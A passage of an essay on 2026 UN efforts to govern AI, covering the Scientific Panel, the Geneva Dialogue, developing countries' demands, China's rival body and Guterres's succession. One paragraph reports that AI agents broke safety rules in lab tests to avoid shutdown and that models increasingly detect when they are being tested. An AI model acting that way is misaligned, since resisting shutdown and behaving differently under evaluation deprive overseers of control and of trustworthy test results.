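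Companies might also capture an agency. Inspectors would need expertise that few people outside the leading laboratories have, and standards written with those laboratories' help could shut out smaller rivals. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for international cooperation on frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Self-interest can't fully explain their requests, however. Amodei had also asked companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access, as Roytburg notes, and both would burden Anthropic.

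The deepest worry about a global AI regulator is that nobody could leave its jurisdiction. Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), preferred a federation of free states to a single world power, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism". The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), argued that freer and richer rivals had helped bring down totalitarian regimes, and that a world government would have no such rivals. Their reasoning also applies to an AI agency, though neither was writing about one. A developer who thinks one country's rules are foolish can move to another, but a global regulator's bad rule would apply everywhere, and no country would be left to show that a different rule works better. This is also the best version of Kratsios's claim that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would keep people from the benefits of AI.

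Defenders of an agency can answer that it need not resemble a world government. A treaty would create it, and states can leave treaties. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The founders could also give the United States a veto or a permanent seat on the board. But both safeguards would weaken the agency. A limit on dangerous AI might fail when it was most needed if any country could withdraw, and an agency that its strongest members could block would have little power over the companies it was meant to inspect. Giving the agency more power to stop dangerous projects would also increase the harm it could do if the wrong people controlled it.

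Power is also becoming concentrated without any global authority. The Panel's first report found that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, according to Tanner and colleagues. Bengio told the Security Council that three major threats require international cooperation: concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Morocco's delegate had warned in June that, without common action, closed circles would write the rules and billions of people would have no part in them.

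The American government's conduct supports this reply. In a September social media post, Trump claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and Roytburg reports that the Trump administration had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Foreigners who rely on these companies' products have no vote in such decisions.

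So keeping the UN out does not keep power dispersed, but a global agency would not necessarily disperse it either. An agency that licensed a handful of laboratories could make their lead permanent. Narrower agreements carry less of this danger because they need not let an international body decide who may build AI. Amodei suggested to the Council that all countries might agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, and that states could share ways of evaluating the most advanced models.

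### Why object to a panel and a forum?

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has the powers that make governments fear an agency, and a government can ignore a Panel report it dislikes. When several delegations asked in June whether the Panel would make recommendations, Bengio said it would not, because recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel.

Kratsios gave a better reason for opposing them in September 2026. He told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The abandoned plans for a Plenary and a negotiated declaration show that such a drift is possible, and a majority could revive those plans at the 2027 review.

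Even a much stronger Dialogue could not bind the United States. The more realistic risk for the American government is that other countries will copy UN wording into their own laws, which would bind American companies operating there. Boycotting the talks would not remove that risk. CSIS argues that China sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain influence while the United States withdraws. In its AI Action Plan, the administration promises to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which will be difficult if the United States mostly argues that those bodies should not govern AI.

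### Smaller coalitions

The United States has put more effort into groups whose members it can choose. The main one is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Helberg told the summit governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

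Through Pax Silica, the State Department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million for a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Its members can work with both Washington and the UN. The ten newcomers included Costa Rica, which had helped to write Resolution 79/325; El Salvador, which co-chaired the first Dialogue a few days later; and the European Union. But Pax Silica deals with supply and growth, so it cannot replace talks about what AI systems should be allowed to do. The American government has preferred to handle that question through direct dealings, including what the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents.

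Governments that want stricter rules have also begun to act together. Roytburg reports that the mostly European countries that called for an oversight body in September urged binding safety measures and warned that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. Hallas says their proposal resembles one from Anthropic. But the United States and China did not join, and by the Panel's count they hold about 90 per cent of the computing power. An oversight body that could not monitor them would miss most of the activity it was meant to oversee.

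## Have the first report and the first Dialogue given developing countries a say?

Developing countries complain that others have been writing the rules for AI without them. Only seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all seven of the non-UN initiatives that the Advisory Body examined in 2024. These included the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Another 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

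The first of these figures is partly an artefact, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 members could have joined all seven. The figure of 118 is harder to dismiss, but it counts endorsements of particular documents, and people often quote it more loosely. The Panel's first report describes the 118 as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions", although UNESCO's member states, which include nearly all of them, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. These countries had discussed AI inside the UN system but were missing from the smaller groups where the countries that build AI did much of their negotiating.

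### What the Group of 77 and China asks for

The bloc wants a share of the technology as well as a part in making the rules. At the General Assembly's briefing on 19 June 2026, Uruguay read out the bloc's requests for capacity-building, affordable finance, technology transfer and access to data, according to UN Transcripts. The bloc also wanted international frameworks that guarantee developing countries "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance, and asked how to deal with intellectual property barriers.

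Individual member states raised more specific concerns. Uganda said that developing countries lacked the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems, and asked the Panel to study ways of sharing profits so that the Global South would be more than a source of raw data. Costa Rica did not want Latin America and the Caribbean to become a testing ground for other regions' technology. Bangladesh asked how countries that mainly use AI rather than develop it could prevent others from exploiting their dependence on large technology companies.

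That month, an American export-control directive made Bangladesh's question a practical one. It forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*).

### What the Panel reported

The Panel released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The members had first met in March. They held a three-day meeting in Madrid in April and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. Seven working groups covered subjects from economics to child safety. At the end, each member could approve the text or have a disagreement recorded in it. Bengio said that nobody recorded a disagreement and that no single member could have blocked publication.

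Developing countries are well represented by nationality. Seventeen of the 40 members come from Group of 77 states, and eight of those are African. The United States and China have two each. Nationality is an imperfect guide, since some members work in richer countries. For example, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari of Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon.

The Panel found that AI capabilities are growing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The Panel's figures end in May, which Ressa said at the launch already felt like a while ago.

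Safeguards have not kept up. Scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act by themselves, will follow their instructions, and some agents have broken safety rules in laboratory tests to avoid a shutdown. Leading models are also getting better at detecting when someone is testing them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

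All countries other than the United States and China together had only 10 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. That figure measures where the machines are, and a company in Nairobi can still rent chips in Virginia. But renting does not give a country much control. The Panel warned that a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services risks "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit".

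Some of the plainest evidence for that warning comes from language. Machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. A country with access to the same model as everyone else can therefore still get a more dangerous product.

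The Panel also gave examples of benefits, such as AI helping to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. The screening worked because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. But research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places, and the Panel cannot fill that gap by itself because it can only synthesise existing studies.

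### Evidence without advice

The Group of 77 and China had asked in June whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", especially for developing countries. China separately wanted "pragmatic recommendations for AI development", and Kenya and the Philippines also expected recommendations. Bengio refused to give any, arguing that advice would politicise the Panel. Under this division of labour, the scientists would supply the evidence and governments would bring their values and preferences to the Dialogue.

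At the launch on 1 July, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio repeated that recommendations were not the Panel's job. Ressa replied that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", according to the United Nations transcript. But the Dialogue in Geneva could only discuss the question, because it cannot make decisions.

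Limiting the Panel to scientific assessment is hardest on poorer countries. A government with its own AI institute can turn an assessment into policy, but fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and a small ministry might get more use from a page of advice than from a long review of evidence. The Group of 77 is divided, though, since India wanted the Panel to stay away from policy. Recommending technology transfer would also mean taking sides between the governments that want the technology and those whose companies own it.

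The Panel came closer to giving advice than its co-chairs suggested. It listed measures that could narrow the AI divide, including regional safety institutes, joint doctoral programmes and cheaper access to models for local developers. It wrote that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, "may help", and that a UN platform was "one promising option" for continuous talks among AI developers, governments and scientists. A minister could choose from these options, but the Panel did not give their costs or rank them by priority.

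### Independent of whom?

Some developing countries had a different idea of an independent Panel from richer ones. During the 2025 negotiations, the Group of 77 wanted governments to have a role in guiding the Panel, and richer countries strongly opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The richer countries largely won that argument, but the Panel still depends on donors. Its first four were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded by a technology fortune. The secretariat acknowledged that the Panel could not have done its work without them.

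Tucker, Dignum and their co-authors, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, do not regard these donations as evidence of capture, but they object that the UN named the donors without disclosing amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of the members' interests. They also criticise the Panel for smoothing over disagreements and for relying heavily on evidence from AI developers while warning that developers assess themselves. Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body, which proposed the Panel. They propose remedies including published methods, records of deliberations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientists and the UN digital office that runs their secretariat.

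Ressa had described the Panel's existing safeguards to the Assembly in June. Members disclose conflicts of interest continually rather than once, their deliberations are confidential, and strict rules limit who may attend meetings or see documents. Each member has also promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules could keep a company or a ministry out of the drafting, but they give outsiders no way to check that they have worked, and confidentiality makes checking harder.

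The critics are most persuasive about declarations of interest. Publishing them would take little effort, and the European Medicines Agency already puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Ressa also gives some support to their complaint about consensus. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" because 40 people had to agree on it. Readers cannot tell how far individual members would have gone, or on which subjects. The critics are less convincing when they say it is unclear whether governments filter the Panel's work, since Resolution 79/325 does not require governments to approve the text and the Panel states that it had full discretion over the content.

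Tucker and colleagues also question the Panel's priorities. They think it emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covered inequality and harm from systems already in use in much less depth. The emphasis may be justified, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease would also harm countries without AI laboratories. But without an account of how the members ranked their topics, a government in the Global South cannot tell whether its concerns received less attention on their merits or for some other reason.

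### What happened in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Geneva hosted two other large digital meetings that week, so overlapping registrations might explain the difference.

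Even on the lower figure, only about 30 of the UN's 193 members stayed away, so well over 80 of the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count must have sent a delegation. By this measure, the Dialogue did what its founders promised, and no earlier summit outside the UN had nearly as broad an attendance.

The Dialogue's co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

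- AI can support development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, rather than only gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform".

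The first two points are close to the Group of 77's position, but the wording is now "access to relevant technologies and resources" instead of "technology transfer", and there is no mention of intellectual property. The points call for sustained investment without naming a donor, a sum or a date. The last point welcomes the UN as a host but gives it no further task.

Civil-society groups had asked the co-chairs for firmer conclusions, including red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulative AI design, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the four points contains a prohibition. Governments also left Geneva without agreeing on how to test advanced models or who would pay for capacity-building. They lacked the power to settle either matter, but they could have shown more clearly what they wanted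 from the next negotiation.

In the consultations for the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first among its subjects, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is partly because most governments are those of developing countries. A health minister without computers or trained staff may reasonably worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. Campaigners and researchers don't have to run hospitals, so they can concentrate on what AI systems might do to people.

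The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests. Uganda's request for the means to evaluate AI concerns both, as does the problem of models that behave less safely in local languages. In June, Britain urged the Panel to favour access to expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools over "infrastructure alone". A developing country could reply that testing skills are of limited use without chips to run the tests. Governments short of money will still have to choose between a data centre and a safety institute.

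The ranking also matters for what the UN takes up next. Capacity-building is the easier subject for rival powers because it does not require them to restrain their own companies. A Dialogue devoted to it could satisfy most delegations without restricting American and Chinese laboratories. Poorer countries might see a Dialogue devoted only to safety as an attempt to restrict a technology before they have had a chance to use it.

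The next meeting is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments on the "common understandings" that feed into that year's review. Developing countries will then have a chance to influence an agreed text, provided they can afford to send people, which was Zambia's concern in November.

### China's rival offer

China has also courted developing countries with an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, where China wants the organisation to be based. By July 2026 it had 29 signatories. Even if all 29 belonged to the Group of 77, more than 100 members of that bloc had not signed. Guterres spoke at the 2026 conference on 17 July (photograph in McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision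 Entrenches It*), so he was evidently not treating Chinese AI diplomacy as a threat to the UN's.

The attraction is that a country that had no part in writing the G7's or the OECD's principles could be a founding member here. China also promises practical cooperation rather than the discussion the Dialogue offers. In June China's delegate told the Assembly that the world did not want an "AI iron curtain" and called on countries to share knowledge and open-source technology.

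Doubts about the organisation concern what members would receive, since signing does not entitle a country to a particular number of chips or amount of money. China has a much smaller share of the world's AI computing power than the United States, and American export controls restrict its supply of the best chips, so it has little hardware to spare. Its most useful contribution to developing countries is probably its open-weight models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and adapt. The Panel noted that users of such models can keep sensitive data at home and that the producer cannot revoke access. This protects users against another suspension like the one in June, but countries can download the models without joining the organisation.

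Membership of the organisation might bring valuable training, technical help and a role in setting standards. It would also draw members towards Chinese suppliers, much as the American export programme draws its participants towards American ones. China's proposal did not offer outsiders the right to inspect Chinese laboratories, so the organisation could give developing countries a say in how China helps them but not in how it builds its most powerful systems.

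### The Barbados summit and Guterres's last request

On 23 November 2026, a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, tried to combine the two priorities that had divided the consultations. It issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

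The pools are more specific than anything in the four points from Geneva. A small island state has little reason to build a large data centre, but several neighbours could share one. They would still have to buy the chips from the same few manufacturers, and nobody has yet committed the money. In July, Guterres had promised to soon propose ways to help countries build AI capacity, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

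In Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with "independent and credible oversight". He suggested they could begin with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

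Guterres's new request sets a deadline and lists tasks but does not propose an agency, whereas in 2023 he favoured one modelled on the IAEA, with no deadline and few details of what it would do. He or his advisers had earlier associated testing, oversight and incident reporting with a new UN body. Governments could now assign these tasks to national institutes, a treaty organisation or a network of existing bodies. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but it leaves open who would carry out the oversight and whether a company or government could refuse it. The article, by the news agency AFP, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

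The year that Guterres allowed would end in November 2027, during the General Assembly session that reviews the Compact. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press for it. As of 4 December, the Security Council had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on a successor for the Assembly to appoint. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the results of the latest poll, held on 30 November. A "discourage" vote from a permanent member matters most because it can signal a veto.

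| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan heads UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. The Panel took its figure of 118 excluded countries from UNCTAD's 2025 technology report, and when the report was published, Grynspan called for countries to create a global AI framework together. Grossi runs the IAEA and has promoted nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centres. *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials are considering an acting chief or an extension of Guterres's term in case the Council remains deadlocked. A caretaker would have little authority to hold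 governments to a deadline that none of them has accepted.
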